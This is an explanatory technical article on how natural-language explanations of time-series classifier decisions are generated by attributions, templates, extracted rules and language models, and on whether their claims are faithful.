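# Natural-language explanations of time-series classifier decisions: how they are generated and whether their claims can be trusted

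## What an explanation of a time-series decision claims

A time series is a set of measurements in time order, such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat or the force inside a factory press during one stroke. A time-series classifier is a program that assigns a time series to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "normal" or "anomalous". Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and compute their output through a long chain of arithmetic that nobody can read as a reason. A natural-language explanation is a sentence or short paragraph that offers a reason for one output. In *TSXplain*, Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues (2019) described what they believed was the first system to write such explanations for time-series classification.

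In an invented example, a machine has three sensors, which measure pressure, torque and temperature. Each sensor is a channel that records one value at each of 50 moments, or time steps. (The layout copies a synthetic data set that Munir and colleagues used.) Pressure and torque look ordinary throughout, but temperature jumps at step 31 and then falls back. The classifier outputs "anomalous", with probability 0.94.

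The classifier takes this input as a grid of 50 rows and 3 columns, or 150 numbers, and outputs one probability. The output of 0.94 doesn't show an operator which of the 150 numbers mattered. To fill this gap, a separate procedure can examine the trained classifier and its input and produce an account of the decision, called a post-hoc explanation.

Some classifiers need no separate procedure to explain their decisions. One simple kind gives a new series the class of the most similar stored series, and that comparison is the explanation. Fauvel, Masson and Fromont (2020), in *A Performance-Explainability Framework to Benchmark Machine Learning Methods*, rated such explanations perfectly faithful, but ranked the classifier below a neural network and a feature-based method, using published accuracies on 35 public data sets. The more accurate classifiers relied on a separate procedure for their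 explanations, which Fauvel and colleagues rated imperfect.

### Attribution and masking

Most post-hoc explanations of time-series decisions start from an attribution, which scores each time step and channel by its estimated influence on the classifier's output. The machine example has 150 such scores. A positive score usually means the value pushed the output towards the predicted class, and a negative score means it pushed the output away.

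One way to get the scores is to compute the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a single input value changed by a tiny amount. Munir and colleagues used its absolute value, |∂y/∂x<sub>j</sub>|, where y is the output and x<sub>j</sub> is one input value. But a very confident classifier may barely respond to a tiny change, even at the point that determined its decision. Munir and colleagues therefore trained their network with a penalty that discouraged extreme confidence.

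Integrated Gradients, a widely used alternative, looks at more than one spot. It starts from a neutral baseline series x̂, say a flat line, moves in small steps towards the real series x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG<sub>i</sub>(x) = (x<sub>i</sub> − x̂<sub>i</sub>) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x<sub>i</sub> (x̂ + t(x − x̂)) dt

Here f is the classifier's output, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x̂), a property called completeness. If the classifier gives the flat line a probability of 0.10 for "anomalous", the 150 scores in the machine example sum to 0.84, of which temperature at step 31 might contribute 0.60. A different baseline gives different scores, so the 0.60 is relative to the series chosen to represent "nothing happening".

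Masking, a cruder method, replaces chosen data points with filler values and runs the classifier again. Munir and colleagues use a straight line from the last point before the gap to the first point after it. If this flattens the temperature peak and the probability of "anomalous" falls from 0.94 to 0.20, that is decent evidence that the peak mattered. The evidence is weaker if the filler makes the input off-distribution (unlike the training data), because that alone can change the output. Masking can produce attributions, and it can also test a finished explanation. The flip check does this by masking the points named in the text and checking whether the predicted class changes.

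All these scores assign credit to each point separately. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) notes, without endorsing it, the assumption behind reading such scores as an explanation, which is that the parts of the input contribute independently. This assumption would fail if, for example, a classifier responded to high temperature only while torque was low. Both readings would then receive some credit, but no score would show that the response depends on their combination.

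### Why scores over a curve are hard to read

A viewer can recognise the highlighted pixels in a photograph of a dog as an ear, but steps 29 to 33 of a temperature curve may not look like anything recognisable. *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations* (Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence in time series as "temporal, visual, and hard to name". The number of scores adds to the difficulty. A recording of two and a half seconds from a phone's motion sensors, with nine channels and 128 steps, yields 1,152 of them. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) adds that many steps and channels often appear equally influential, which makes the scores hard to interpret for a reader without domain expertise.

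Scoring time steps can fail to show how a classifier reaches its decision. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) demonstrated this on a hand-built classifier that distinguished plain oscillations of around 1 cycle per second from those of around 4. The network had two filters, one for slow oscillations and one for fast ones, so its mechanism was known exactly. Integrated Gradients over the time steps highlighted a periodic pattern of points from which nobody could work out that mechanism. When Kechris and colleagues computed the scores over frequencies instead, the 1-cycle component stood out for one class and the 4-cycle component for the other.

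This matters for text as much as for pictures. A sentence such as "step 31 was decisive" can explain a decision based on a peak, but not one based on the oscillation, because the oscillation isn't located at any single time step. Text can also name a frequency, a trend or a slow recovery, but only if the method that generates the explanation has found one.

### Three claims in one sentence

An explanation system might print this sentence for the machine: "the alarm was raised because temperature peaked at step 31, which suggests overheating". The sentence makes three claims, and each needs different evidence. The claim that temperature peaked at step 31 is about the signal and can be checked against the recorded numbers. The claim that this reading drove the output is about the classifier, and testing it requires experiments on the classifier. The claim that the machine is overheating is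 about the machine itself, and someone has to measure its temperature directly to check it.

The claims can come apart completely, as the following invented situations show.

| What happened | Signal | Classifier | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature peaked because of a loose sensor cable. The classifier responded to a small dip in torque. | true | false | false |
| Temperature dropped sharply at step 31 and the text calls the drop a peak. The classifier did respond to that reading. The machine is cool. | false | true | false |
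| A bearing far from the sensor is overheating. Temperature stayed flat and the classifier responded to torque. | false | false | true |

Suppose a classifier relies on a sharp temperature drop at step 31, and the explanation attributes the decision to that step but says "because temperature peaked." Read strictly, the explanation is false, since there was no peak. But it identifies the right step, which a test that masks step 31 would confirm. It helps to assess the location of the evidence separately from its description, since a system can get either one wrong alone.

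The split between classifier and machine occurs in practice. In *Right on Time*, Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) recorded sensor data from a high-speed press that makes metal parts and trained a neural network to recognise defective runs. The press's speed did not affect the quality of the parts, but it changed the shape of the force curve and happened to correlate with defects in the training data. The network learned to rely on speed. Its attributions concentrated on two stretches in the middle of the curve, and an expert could tell that these vary with speed and should not affect the classification. On test data where speed did not predict defects, the network's balanced accuracy averaged 0.66 over five runs, against 0.95 for a network trained on data without the misleading correlation.

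An explanation that read "classified as defective because of the force in the middle of the stroke" would have correctly described what that network relied on, even though that force is not a real sign of a defect. It would also have been useful because it exposes the network's fault. Kraus and colleagues used this kind of information to penalise the network for relying on the marked stretches, and accuracy rose to 0.82. An explanation that mentioned a real sign of a defect would have sounded more sensible but hidden the problem.

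A reader in a factory may take "because" to mean a cause in the machine, but a post-hoc explanation can at best identify what caused the classifier to produce its output. Fauvel and colleagues note that machine learning generally exploits statistical associations and gives no information about causal relations among the things measured. A claim such as "which suggests overheating" therefore needs support from engineering knowledge or an inspection, because testing the classifier cannot provide it.

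### Factual accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility

The claim about the signal is judged by its factual accuracy, meaning whether it describes the signal correctly, regardless of what the classifier used. The claim about the classifier is judged by its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reports what the classifier used. Plausibility is how convincing the whole sentence is to a reader. In the example, it comes largely from the diagnosis, because engineers expect hot machines to cause alarms and so "overheating" makes the rest easy to accept. An explanation can be plausible even if none of its claims are true, including the diagnosis.

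The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility comes from research on language-processing systems, and its standard formulation is Jacovi and Goldberg's. They worried that researchers kept measuring one and reporting the other. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation for it. If the judge mistakenly believes that the explanation gives the program's actual reasons, a persuasive explanation is worse than an unconvincing one.

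Two of their conclusions apply directly to testing time-series explanations. They hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already understood the classifier would not need one. They also hold that comparing an explanation with an expert's own reasons does not measure faithfulness, because an expert knows what the classifier *should* have used. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022), a thesis on systems that combine images and text, quotes a definition that likewise distinguishes a sound argument for the right answer from a description of how the system reached it. For the press, an expert's account of what defects look like would have been an excellent argument but a false description of how the classifier reached its decision.

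An explanation can help people make better decisions and still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlighted word would misrepresent what the system relied on.

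An explanation can be useful without being perfectly faithful. Any short account of 150 numbers and a neural network leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue for judging faithfulness by degree, such as whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. How to measure that degree remains unsettled. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. The tiny, hand-built classifier of Kechris and colleagues is a rare exception.

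### Where error enters

A post-hoc textual explanation is usually generated in two steps. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) defines these steps for text classifiers, and the same scheme applies unchanged to time-series classifiers. An explainer e takes the input W and the model m and returns scores, e(W, m) = S. A verbalizer v then takes the input and the scores and returns a text, v(W, S) = S<sub>V</sub>. In this scheme the verbalizer has no access to the model, so everything it can properly report about the decision has to come through S.

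An attribution may miss what the classifier used. Pourghasem (2025), in *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, tested four attribution methods on artificial data that had spikes in three channels, where only the spikes in one channel determined the class. The two classifiers were right at least 99.5 per cent of the time, so they must have used the spikes in that channel. The best method located those spikes with an average precision of 0.963, where 1 is perfect, but two others never scored above 0.022. A text that faithfully described the results of those two methods would have made false claims about the classifiers.

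The text may also misreport the attribution. Feldhus and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 texts with a score after each word and asked for an explanation in prose. For a news item, the model presented "group" and "growth" as important, although they were among the lowest-scoring words. For a film review, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". Pourghasem found a mistake specific to sensor data: Llama-3-70B sometimes treated the attribution scores as sensor readings and inferred body movements from them. In the machine example, this would be like reporting a score of 0.60 at step 31 as a temperature of 0.60.

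Omission is a milder fault of the same step. Feldhus and colleagues measure it by coverage, the share of the total attribution that belongs to the words the text mentions. If the absolute scores in the machine example sum to 1.20 and the text mentions only temperature at step 31, which has a score of 0.60, coverage is 0.5. A good explanation need not reach 1, since a text that listed all 150 values would be useless. But "because temperature peaked" sounds like a complete explanation, even though half of the estimated influence comes from other values.

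Errors in the attribution and in the text written from it can cancel out. Suppose the attribution wrongly favours torque at time step 12, but a language model writes about the temperature peak instead because the peak stands out in the plot. If the classifier did use the peak, the sentence is true by luck, and the same system will write the same kind of sentence when the classifier did not use the peak.

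For this reason, it helps to check what a study means by "faithfulness". Feldhus and colleagues use a separate term, "explainer-faithfulness", for agreement between the text and the scores, but Pourghasem calls this agreement "faithfulness". In Pourghasem's artificial data, the decisive spikes are known, so the attribution can be checked against them. The other data set consists of phone recordings of people walking, sitting or lying down. Nobody knows which points the classifier used there, so even if a text is rated highly faithful, the scores behind it may be wrong.

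## Writing explanations with templates and rules

A template is a fixed sentence with gaps that a program fills with computed values. Because a person writes the wording in advance, a template cannot turn "good premise" into "bad premise", as GPT-3.5 did for Feldhus and colleagues. TSXplain, the 2019 system of Munir and colleagues, uses templates. Earlier systems that explained image classifiers or self-driving cars in text had often trained a second neural network to write the explanation. Munir and colleagues objected that this adds another opaque layer, and instead applied hand-written rules to standard statistics, which a user can partly check by looking at a plot.

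### From gradients to a sentence

TSXplain runs only when the classifier has labelled a series anomalous. It takes the absolute gradient at every input point, written here as I<sub>j</sub>, and rescales these values to lie between 0 and 1:

I<sub>j</sub><sup>scaled</sup> = (I<sub>j</sub> − min I) / (max I − min I)

The most influential points become the named points, meaning the ones that the text presents as having mattered.

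A separate module calculates statistics from the raw signal, without using the network. Some indicate whether a single reading is a peak, a valley or the maximum of the series. Others describe the whole series, which the module often first cuts into blocks of n readings.

| Feature | How TSXplain computes it |
|---|---|
| Lumpiness | The variance within each block, then the variance of those variances. It is high when some stretches are noisy and others calm. |
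| Level shift | The largest difference in mean between neighbouring blocks. |
| KL score | The largest difference between neighbouring blocks on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how their readings are distributed. |
| Number of peaks | The peaks that still stand out from the noise after smoothing at several widths. |
| Ratio beyond r-sigma | The share of readings that lie r standard deviations away from the mean. |

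A tree of hand-written rules then assembles the text. For an influential point, the rules check whether it is the highest peak, and whether the level shift and the KL score lie above or below set thresholds. Each outcome has its own wording. Further rules add the channel's mean, standard deviation, number of peaks and number of points above the mean as supporting arguments.

The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the temperature channel of the machine example consisted only of steps 29 to 33, with these invented readings and gradients:

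| Step | Reading | Gradient | Absolute gradient | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 31 | 6 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 32 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 33 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

The absolute gradients range from 0.02 to 0.42, so step 32, for example, scores (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.42 − 0.02) = 0.2. If the rules keep only steps that score above 0.5, only step 31 remains. This example uses one feature, the distance from the mean. The five readings have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so the reading at step 31 is (6 − 2) / 2 = 2 standard deviations above the mean. A template in the style of TSXplain would produce: "The most influential channel is temperature, because of an anomalous data point at step 31 with a value of 6. This point is 2 standard deviations away from the mean of the series."

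A novice would see only the first of these two sentences, because the novice text includes only the channel, the step and the value. The expert text can be much longer. One published example, for a torque signal, gives the value at step 37 as −2.4982, identifies it as the lowest valley and the minimum of the series, and gives the mean and standard deviation. It also includes a level shift of 1.1573 and a KL score of 3.5623. The last line gives the system's confidence, which depends on the result of a flip check.

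### What the TSXplain sentence leaves out

Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the influence. If the gradient at step 31 were −0.42, a slightly higher temperature would make the classifier less likely to output "anomalous", so the height of the peak would count, at least locally, against the alarm. But the scaled score would still be 1, so the operator would read the same sentence.

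The scaling also discards the size of the influence. If all five gradients were a thousand times smaller, the last column of the table would not change, although the output would barely respond to any of the readings. Some point always receives the top score, unless all the gradients are equal, in which case the formula divides by zero. Printing the largest unscaled gradient beside the sentence would show when the gradients are this small, but the published texts do not include it. Munir and colleagues added a penalty on extreme confidence to the training, which makes vanishing gradients less likely. However, someone whose classifier was already trained without the penalty may have to retrain it before the explanations work properly.

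The word "because" is a more serious problem. In the torque example, the text describes the point as "anomalous because there is/are valley(s) around the mentioned index(s)". The gradient picked out step 37, and a rule then found a valley there and added it to the text. Neither step tests whether the network responds to valleys. It might respond to the steep drop just before step 37, or to any torque reading below −2, and the text would be the same. The sentence presents both the location and the valley as the reason for the decision, although only the location comes from the classifier and the rule derives the valley from the signal.

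The statistics for the whole series are even less directly connected to the decision. The network never received a level shift or a KL score as input, though it may have learned something similar. The torque text introduces its level shift with "also", as if it supported the alarm, but then describes the difference as "relatively low". Testing whether the level shift mattered would require changing it while keeping the reading at step 37 fixed, then checking how the output changes.

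Explanations with fixed wording can also misstate the signal. Another published text explains a decision about radiator positions on a NASA shuttle. It names three points with values of 2.29, −0.01 and 2.53, in a series with a mean of 0.5718 and a standard deviation of 1.2121. The text places them 1.89, −0.01 and 2.09 standard deviations from the mean, but the correct distances are 1.42, −0.48 and 1.62. The printed figures result from dividing each value by the standard deviation without first subtracting the mean. An example from breast cancer screening contains the same error, with 2.40 printed where 1.52 is correct. In the five-step example above, this error would turn 2 standard deviations into 3. A template makes the same mistake every time, so a programmer who finds it can fix it for all later explanations.

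Munir and colleagues admit that the features and rules do not transfer easily from one task to another, and that a new task may lack a suitable set of features. The first step in calculating lumpiness, for example, is to remove a daily cycle, which makes sense for weeks of electricity readings but not for 50 readings from a machine. Someone has to choose the statistics, set the thresholds and write the sentences again for each application.

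### Rules extracted from attributions

PHAR, a method by Mozolewski and colleagues, avoids most of this manual work by deriving a new rule for each decision. It starts with scores from a standard attribution method such as SHAP or LIME, both of which alter the input many times and estimate each reading's influence from the changes in the output. PHAR keeps the readings with the largest absolute scores, for example the top tenth. It then randomly varies these readings together around their actual values and runs the classifier on each variant. For each reading, it records an interval within which the predicted class stays the same, then joins the intervals with "and" to form a rule.

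The rule comes with its coverage and confidence. Coverage is the share of test series that satisfy all the rule's conditions, and confidence is the share of those series that the classifier assigns to the class named in the rule.

Mozolewski and colleagues print the rules for one heartbeat from ECG200, a public set of 200 recordings with 96 time steps each. The rule derived from SHAP assigns the heartbeat to class 0 if 14 conditions hold. The first two are that the reading at step 4 is between −0.92 and 0.52 standard deviations from the training mean, and that the reading at step 5 is between −1.36 and 0.21. The other twelve have the same form. The rule has a confidence of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.02.

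That perfect confidence probably gives no evidence that the rule holds for other heartbeats. The test set was a quarter of the recordings, or 50 heartbeats, so a rule that covers 0.02 of them applies to only one, presumably the one it explains. Anchor, an older method that searches for short rules directly, produced a more informative rule for the same heartbeat: the reading at step 42 is at most 0.58 and the reading at step 51 is at most 0.23. Ten test heartbeats satisfied this rule, and the classifier put nine of them in class 0.

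Taken literally, an "if … then" rule means that the listed readings are enough for the class, whatever the rest of the heartbeat looks like. The random variation in PHAR does not test this, because it leaves all the other readings at their actual values. The confidence figure tests it only when the rule covers more than one or two cases.

The intervals also do not confirm that the listed readings mattered, a claim that still depends entirely on the SHAP attribution. They show ranges within which the prediction stays the same, not changes that would alter it. If SHAP wrongly selected a reading that has no effect on the classifier, varying it would never change the class, and PHAR would still give it an interval.

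The attributions also disagree for this heartbeat. The SHAP rule concentrates on steps 4 to 11 and 22 to 30, while the LIME rule lies mostly between steps 36 and 56. PHAR can merge such rules in several ways, such as pooling all the conditions, pruning them with a regression, or keeping only the rule with the highest confidence. Under the last option, the LIME and SHAP rules tied, and PHAR chose the LIME rule because of a preset order of methods. An operator who saw only that rule would learn that the middle of the heartbeat mattered, but not that an equally rated rule pointed to the beginning.

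Rules can also be too long to follow easily. Mozolewski and colleagues penalise rules with more than ten conditions, partly because human short-term memory is limited. In their tests on 43 data sets, the rules still averaged 23.6 conditions before merging and 42.6 after.

### Rises, falls and peaks

People looking at a curve tend to see rises and peaks rather than limits on individual readings. Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio, in *Interpreting Black-Box Time Series Classifiers using Parameterised Event Primitives*, therefore explain a decision through events. The events are rises and falls, each with a start, a duration and an average slope, and local peaks and troughs, each with a time and a value. The method makes many variants of the series by overwriting random stretches, extracts the events from each variant and groups similar events. It then fits a linear equation that predicts the classifier's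 output from the number of events in each group, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original. Each group's coefficient serves as its importance.

This improves on TSXplain by making the description part of what is tested. The equation estimates whether the output changes with the number of rises of a certain kind, whereas TSXplain finds an influential point and looks up its shape afterwards. But the equation is only an approximation, and its quality depends on which values fill the overwritten stretches. On 100 heartbeats from ECG200, its average fidelity was 0.76 with zeros and 0.67 with mean values. On 100 recordings of hand movements, the figures were 0.64 and 0.44.

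*L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) combines such explanations into one summary for each class. It merges similar groups of events across series, selects representative series that contain the important groups, and reports the average and spread of their events. An entry would read "local maximum at time 225 ± 8 with value 1.9 ± 0.3" (the numbers are invented). One of the data sets contains light spectra of coffee beans, with position along the spectrum in place of time. For two different networks, the summaries emphasised positions 210 to 240, with tall peaks for Robusta beans and lower peaks alongside troughs for Arabica.

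An entry like this describes a whole class rather than a single decision. The "±" refers to the spread among the selected series, so a particular Robusta sample may have no such peak, and the network may have classified it using something else. The importance ranking also adds up absolute values, which again loses the difference between an event that favoured the class and one that counted against it. Mekonnen and colleagues note that the coffee summaries agree with published spectroscopy, which makes the summaries plausible but does not show that they are faithful.

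Their numerical evidence is a "global faithfulness" score, the average R² of the linear equations, meaning the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the equations account for. Across six data sets and two networks, it ranged from about 0.50 to 0.83, so in the worst case about half of the variation remained unexplained. The score hardly changed when Mekonnen and colleagues merged the groups more aggressively, which they take as a sign that the shorter summaries stay faithful. This inference is weak because the score does not measure whether the merged description is still right. L2GTX fits the equations before it merges anything, so merging can affect the average only by changing which series it selects.

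An earlier method shows that the wording of event rules can easily mislead. Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio (2024), in *A global model-agnostic rule-based XAI method based on Parameterized Event Primitives*, trained a decision tree on event counts to imitate a network. One rule for a heart attack begins "increases from time 70 to 71 with average value 0.79 ≤ 12.5". The threshold of 12.5 applies to the number of rises in a group, and the rise from step 70 to step 71 is the centre of that group. But the rule looks like a comparison between 0.79 and 12.5, and a neighbouring rule seems to require that 0.93 be greater than 12.5. A better wording would be "the heartbeat has at most 12 rises of this kind".

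Even the corrected sentence can mislead readers about where the rises occurred. More than 12 separate rises cannot fit between steps 70 and 71, so the group must extend over a good part of the heartbeat, and step 70 is only an average position. The trees' rules also led to the same class as the networks in only 84 to 89 per cent of cases on average, depending on the data set.

### Logical formulas inside the classifier

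A more radical option is to build the vocabulary of the explanation into the classifier. Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Stars*, do this with signal temporal logic, a formal language that engineers use to specify how a signal should behave over time. In this language, F<sub>[a,b]</sub> means that a condition holds at some moment between a and b, and G<sub>[a,b]</sub> means that it holds throughout. Their classifier, STELLE, produced this explanation for a recording of human movement:

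F<sub>[30,40]</sub>(x<sub>1</sub> ≥ 2.156)

Since the channels are numbered from zero, the formula means that the second channel reaches at least 2.156 at some point between steps 30 and 40, even if only briefly. This claim about the signal is precise, and anyone with the recording can check it.

Translating a formula into English can still add a claim that the formula doesn't make. Another explanation from the same data set is x<sub>0</sub> ≤ −1.9464, which Ferfoglia and colleagues describe as the first channel staying below this value throughout the early part of the recording. But they evaluate formulas at time zero, so a condition without F or G concerns only the first reading, and their description would require a G.

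Before training, STELLE generates at least 1,000 short formulas. It can compute a margin, called robustness, for each one. For the formula above, robustness is the highest value of the second channel between steps 30 and 40, minus 2.156, so a positive margin means the recording satisfies the formula. STELLE combines a measure of how well the series matches each formula with a measure of how unusual the series' margin would be in the other classes. A neural network then predicts the class from these combined values. The formulas therefore take part in the decision, which cannot be said of TSXplain's level shift.

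STELLE's last stage is still a neural network, however, so it needs an attribution method to identify which formulas mattered. It applies Integrated Gradients to the formulas instead of the time steps and selects those that best distinguish the predicted class from the others. Before printing them, it shifts their thresholds so that each formula better separates the explained series from training series of other classes, and it reverses a formula if necessary. The network may therefore not have used the 2.156 in the example in its calculation.

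Ferfoglia and colleagues report that on the three data sets they examined, every explanation of a single decision separated its series perfectly from the other classes. The editing step is designed to produce this result. The measure compares the finished formula with labelled training series, not with the network's behaviour, so a formula can score perfectly and still misrepresent the decision.

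STELLE was also less accurate than several other methods in the same comparison, averaging 0.64 over ten public data sets while they averaged 0.76 or more. Its formulas can also be long. They averaged about four symbols for correctly classified recordings in the movement data, but nine in a data set about epilepsy. When STELLE misclassified an epilepsy recording, a formula for the true class took 34 symbols on average, which few readers could turn into a sentence.

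## Writing explanations with a language model

A large language model continues a text, called the prompt, in fluent prose. Developers don't have to write its sentences in advance for each application, which removes much of the manual work behind TSXplain. But because the wording isn't fixed, the text can contain errors that no programmer put there. The model draws on the prompt and on its training, which covers how people usually walk or what a heart attack looks like on an ECG, but not how the particular classifier being explained makes its decisions.

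### Sorting the scores

Pourghasem used both a template and the language model Llama-3-70B to write explanations from the same attributions. The attributions came from Temporal Integrated Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that cuts the series off after each time step and scores only the newest reading. Much of the work used the artificial Spike data set. Each series has 80 time steps and three channels, numbered 0 to 2. It belongs to class 1 if channel 0 contains a spike and to class 0 otherwise.

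The pipeline first sorts the scores into three levels: strongly influential, moderately influential and not influential. It pools the absolute scores from all test series and runs k-means, an algorithm that here finds three cluster centres such that each score lies close to one of them. The cut-offs are halfway between neighbouring centres c<sub>1</sub> < c<sub>2</sub> < c<sub>3</sub>:

(c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>) / 2 and (c<sub>2</sub> + c<sub>3</sub>) / 2

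For the Spike data, the thresholds were about 1.13 and 6.46. Almost all the scores are close to zero, so c<sub>1</sub> must be too, which puts c<sub>2</sub> at about 2.3 and c<sub>3</sub> at about 10.7. At step 43 of one series, the readings scored 11.84 in channel 0 (strongly influential), −2.59 in channel 1 (moderately influential) and 0.04 in channel 2 (not influential).

Because the cut-offs come from all the series together, some series may have no influential points, whereas TSXplain's scaling gives some point the top score in practically every series. The drawback of shared cut-offs is that the levels depend on the test set. Adding series with much larger scores could change a point from strong to moderate, even if the classifier and the point's own series stayed the same.

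The template for non-experts names up to three channels, with up to three time steps in each, and marks each reading as a positive or negative influence. If no point passes the cut-offs, it prints that the decision "was not based on any specific feature or time step". This is misleading for class 0, because a classifier can tell that channel 0 has no spike only by using that channel's readings. It would be accurate to print that no single reading stood out. The scores are probably near zero because Integrated Gradients compares each reading with a baseline, and replacing one ordinary value with another hardly changes the output.

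### Why the prompts failed

Pourghasem developed the prompts for Llama using one Spike series from each class. The first prompt contained all 240 scores as plain lists in scientific notation, which Llama had trouble comparing. Even with rounded scores, it gave vague intervals such as steps 35 to 39 when only one step mattered. A language model has to count positions to name a step in an unlabelled list of 80 numbers, and it counts unreliably. Labelling each score with its step, as in "43: 11.84", removed the need to count, and the explanation for class 1 became accurate.

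The class 0 series remained a problem. Most of its scores were zero and the others were typically below 0.01, but Llama described some of them as important. The prompt included the instruction to "focus on the most influential features and time steps", which implies that some are influential even when the largest scores are tiny. It did not specify how large a score had to be to matter. Adding the attribution method's range to the prompt did not help, because a range from minus infinity to plus infinity gives no sense of scale.

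Asking Llama for at most three influential points made the problem worse, because it listed exactly three even when none were meaningful. In the class 1 series, only two points passed the k-means cut-offs, so the third was filler. The prompt allowed a shorter list, but the number three was probably a stronger cue than "at most".

Stating the cut-offs in the prompt worked better. With all three levels defined, Llama's explanations were correct that the class 0 series had no strongly influential points, though they sometimes included "slightly influential" points that did not exist. A simpler prompt with a single cut-off of 1.13 worked on both development series, but it defined influential scores as those "higher than 1.13". This excludes −2.59, which the k-means levels include because they use absolute values.

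In the last version, ordinary code compared the scores with the cut-offs. Llama received only the points that passed, or a statement that there were none.

### Ratings of 20 explanations

The thesis compares the last two prompts on 20 Spike series, ten from each class. Pourghasem rated the texts by hand on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Who applied the cut-off | Series | Faithfulness | Completeness | Clarity | Overall satisfaction |
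|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Class 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Llama | Class 0 | 2.60 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 3.20 |
| Llama | All 20 | 3.80 | 4.85 | 5.00 | 4.10 |
| Ordinary code | All 20 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

All the faithfulness failures were in class 0. In some texts, Llama described near-zero scores as being above the cut-off. In others, it correctly reported that no point was influential but then listed steps that had supposedly contributed. A single line of code makes these comparisons without error, so there is little reason to leave them to a language model. The clarity column shows that the false explanations were as clear as the true ones, so readers can't rely on clarity to spot errors.

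These ratings are weak evidence for any finer conclusion, because the person who designed the prompts also rated the results, and one model wrote all the texts. The thesis also reports a standard deviation of 2.42, which is impossible on the stated scale. Ten ratings between 1 and 5 with a mean of 2.60 can have a standard deviation of at most about 2.07. Either some texts received a zero or the calculation contains a mistake.

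"Faithfulness" here means agreement with the attribution, so a score of 5.00 means only that Llama repeated a short list correctly, which a template is designed to do.

An explanation can fail even to agree with the attribution because of an error in the prompt given to Llama. In the published example of the final prompt, the score in channel 1 appears as 2.59, without its minus sign. The omission makes a reading that counted against class 1 look like support for it, and an explanation that repeats the prompt accurately will repeat the error. Channel 1 also has no bearing on the class in these data, although the trained network may have used it. Pourghasem notes that the explanations generally took little account of sign.

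Language models are known to have difficulty interpreting negative scores. Feldhus and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, when explaining text classifiers, interpreted negative scores correctly for all the news items but for only 72.5 per cent of the film reviews. A word with a negative score counts against the predicted class, but because one of the film-review classes was "negative sentiment", GPT-3.5 could easily take the word as evidence of a negative opinion.

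### When the language model knows about the sensors

On the phone recordings, Llama's explanations were mostly accurate when it received only the influential points. To get richer explanations, Pourghasem added a description of the sensors, including that the phone sat upright at the waist with its x-axis pointing up. Llama then began to treat scores as sensor readings. For example, it wrote that a "strong upward acceleration" at time 0 had led the classifier to classify the person as standing.

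The prompt contained no sensor readings. For one recording of a person standing, the only number given for vertical acceleration at time 0 was its attribution score, 9.28, and the description of the axes encouraged an explanation in terms of movement. The score may even have looked like a real reading, since gravity is about 9.8 metres per second squared. But the data set records acceleration in multiples of gravity, so the true value for someone standing still would be close to 1.

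Pourghasem added the instruction "Do NOT infer sensor magnitudes or human motions" and reports that these errors disappeared, but gives no count. An explanation that follows this instruction cannot describe the signal. It can name vertical acceleration at time 0 as influential, but cannot describe the reading as high, low or steady. Pourghasem also tried including the readings of the most influential channels in the prompt. The explanations became generic and repetitive and made less use of the scores, so the final prompt left the readings out.

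An explanation that correctly reports the high score at step 0 can still mislead readers into thinking the classifier relied on a single instant, when it processed the whole recording. Temporal Integrated Gradients measures what each reading adds to the earlier ones. When a person stands still, the first reading already shows how the phone is oriented and the other 127 mostly repeat it, which may be why step 0 scored so highly.

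### Typical examples turned into rules

Martí-Pérez and colleagues had their language model, GPT-5.1, compare prototypes, which are typical series from each class, without giving it any scores. To choose the prototypes, they ran a fast classifier called MiniRocket and grouped the training series by the class it predicted. They then selected three prototypes from each group with k-medoids, which is similar to k-means but uses actual series as centres. They measured similarity with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the time axis so that two similar shapes match even if one occurs later.

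GPT-5.1 received the prototypes as labelled line plots, with instructions to find the regions where the classes differ, write rules with one main idea each, and check that the rules separate the prototypes. An earlier, looser prompt had produced long, overlapping rules. For Chinatown, a data set with 24 time steps, one successful rule placed class 0 at about 0.1 or higher in the early region, and another placed class 1 below about 0.1. For the heartbeats in ECG200, the rules describe the recovery after an early valley as slow in class 0 and fast in class 1, with qualifiers such as "often" and "tends to".

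Selecting prototypes by the predicted class is sensible because the rules then follow the classifier even where it is wrong. But GPT-5.1 is given only the curves and the label assigned to each. Suppose the two groups of heartbeats differ in how fast they recover and how high they start. The classifier might use only the starting height, while GPT-5.1 writes about the recovery because it is easier to see. The rule would then describe a real difference between the classes but give the wrong reason for the classifier's decisions.

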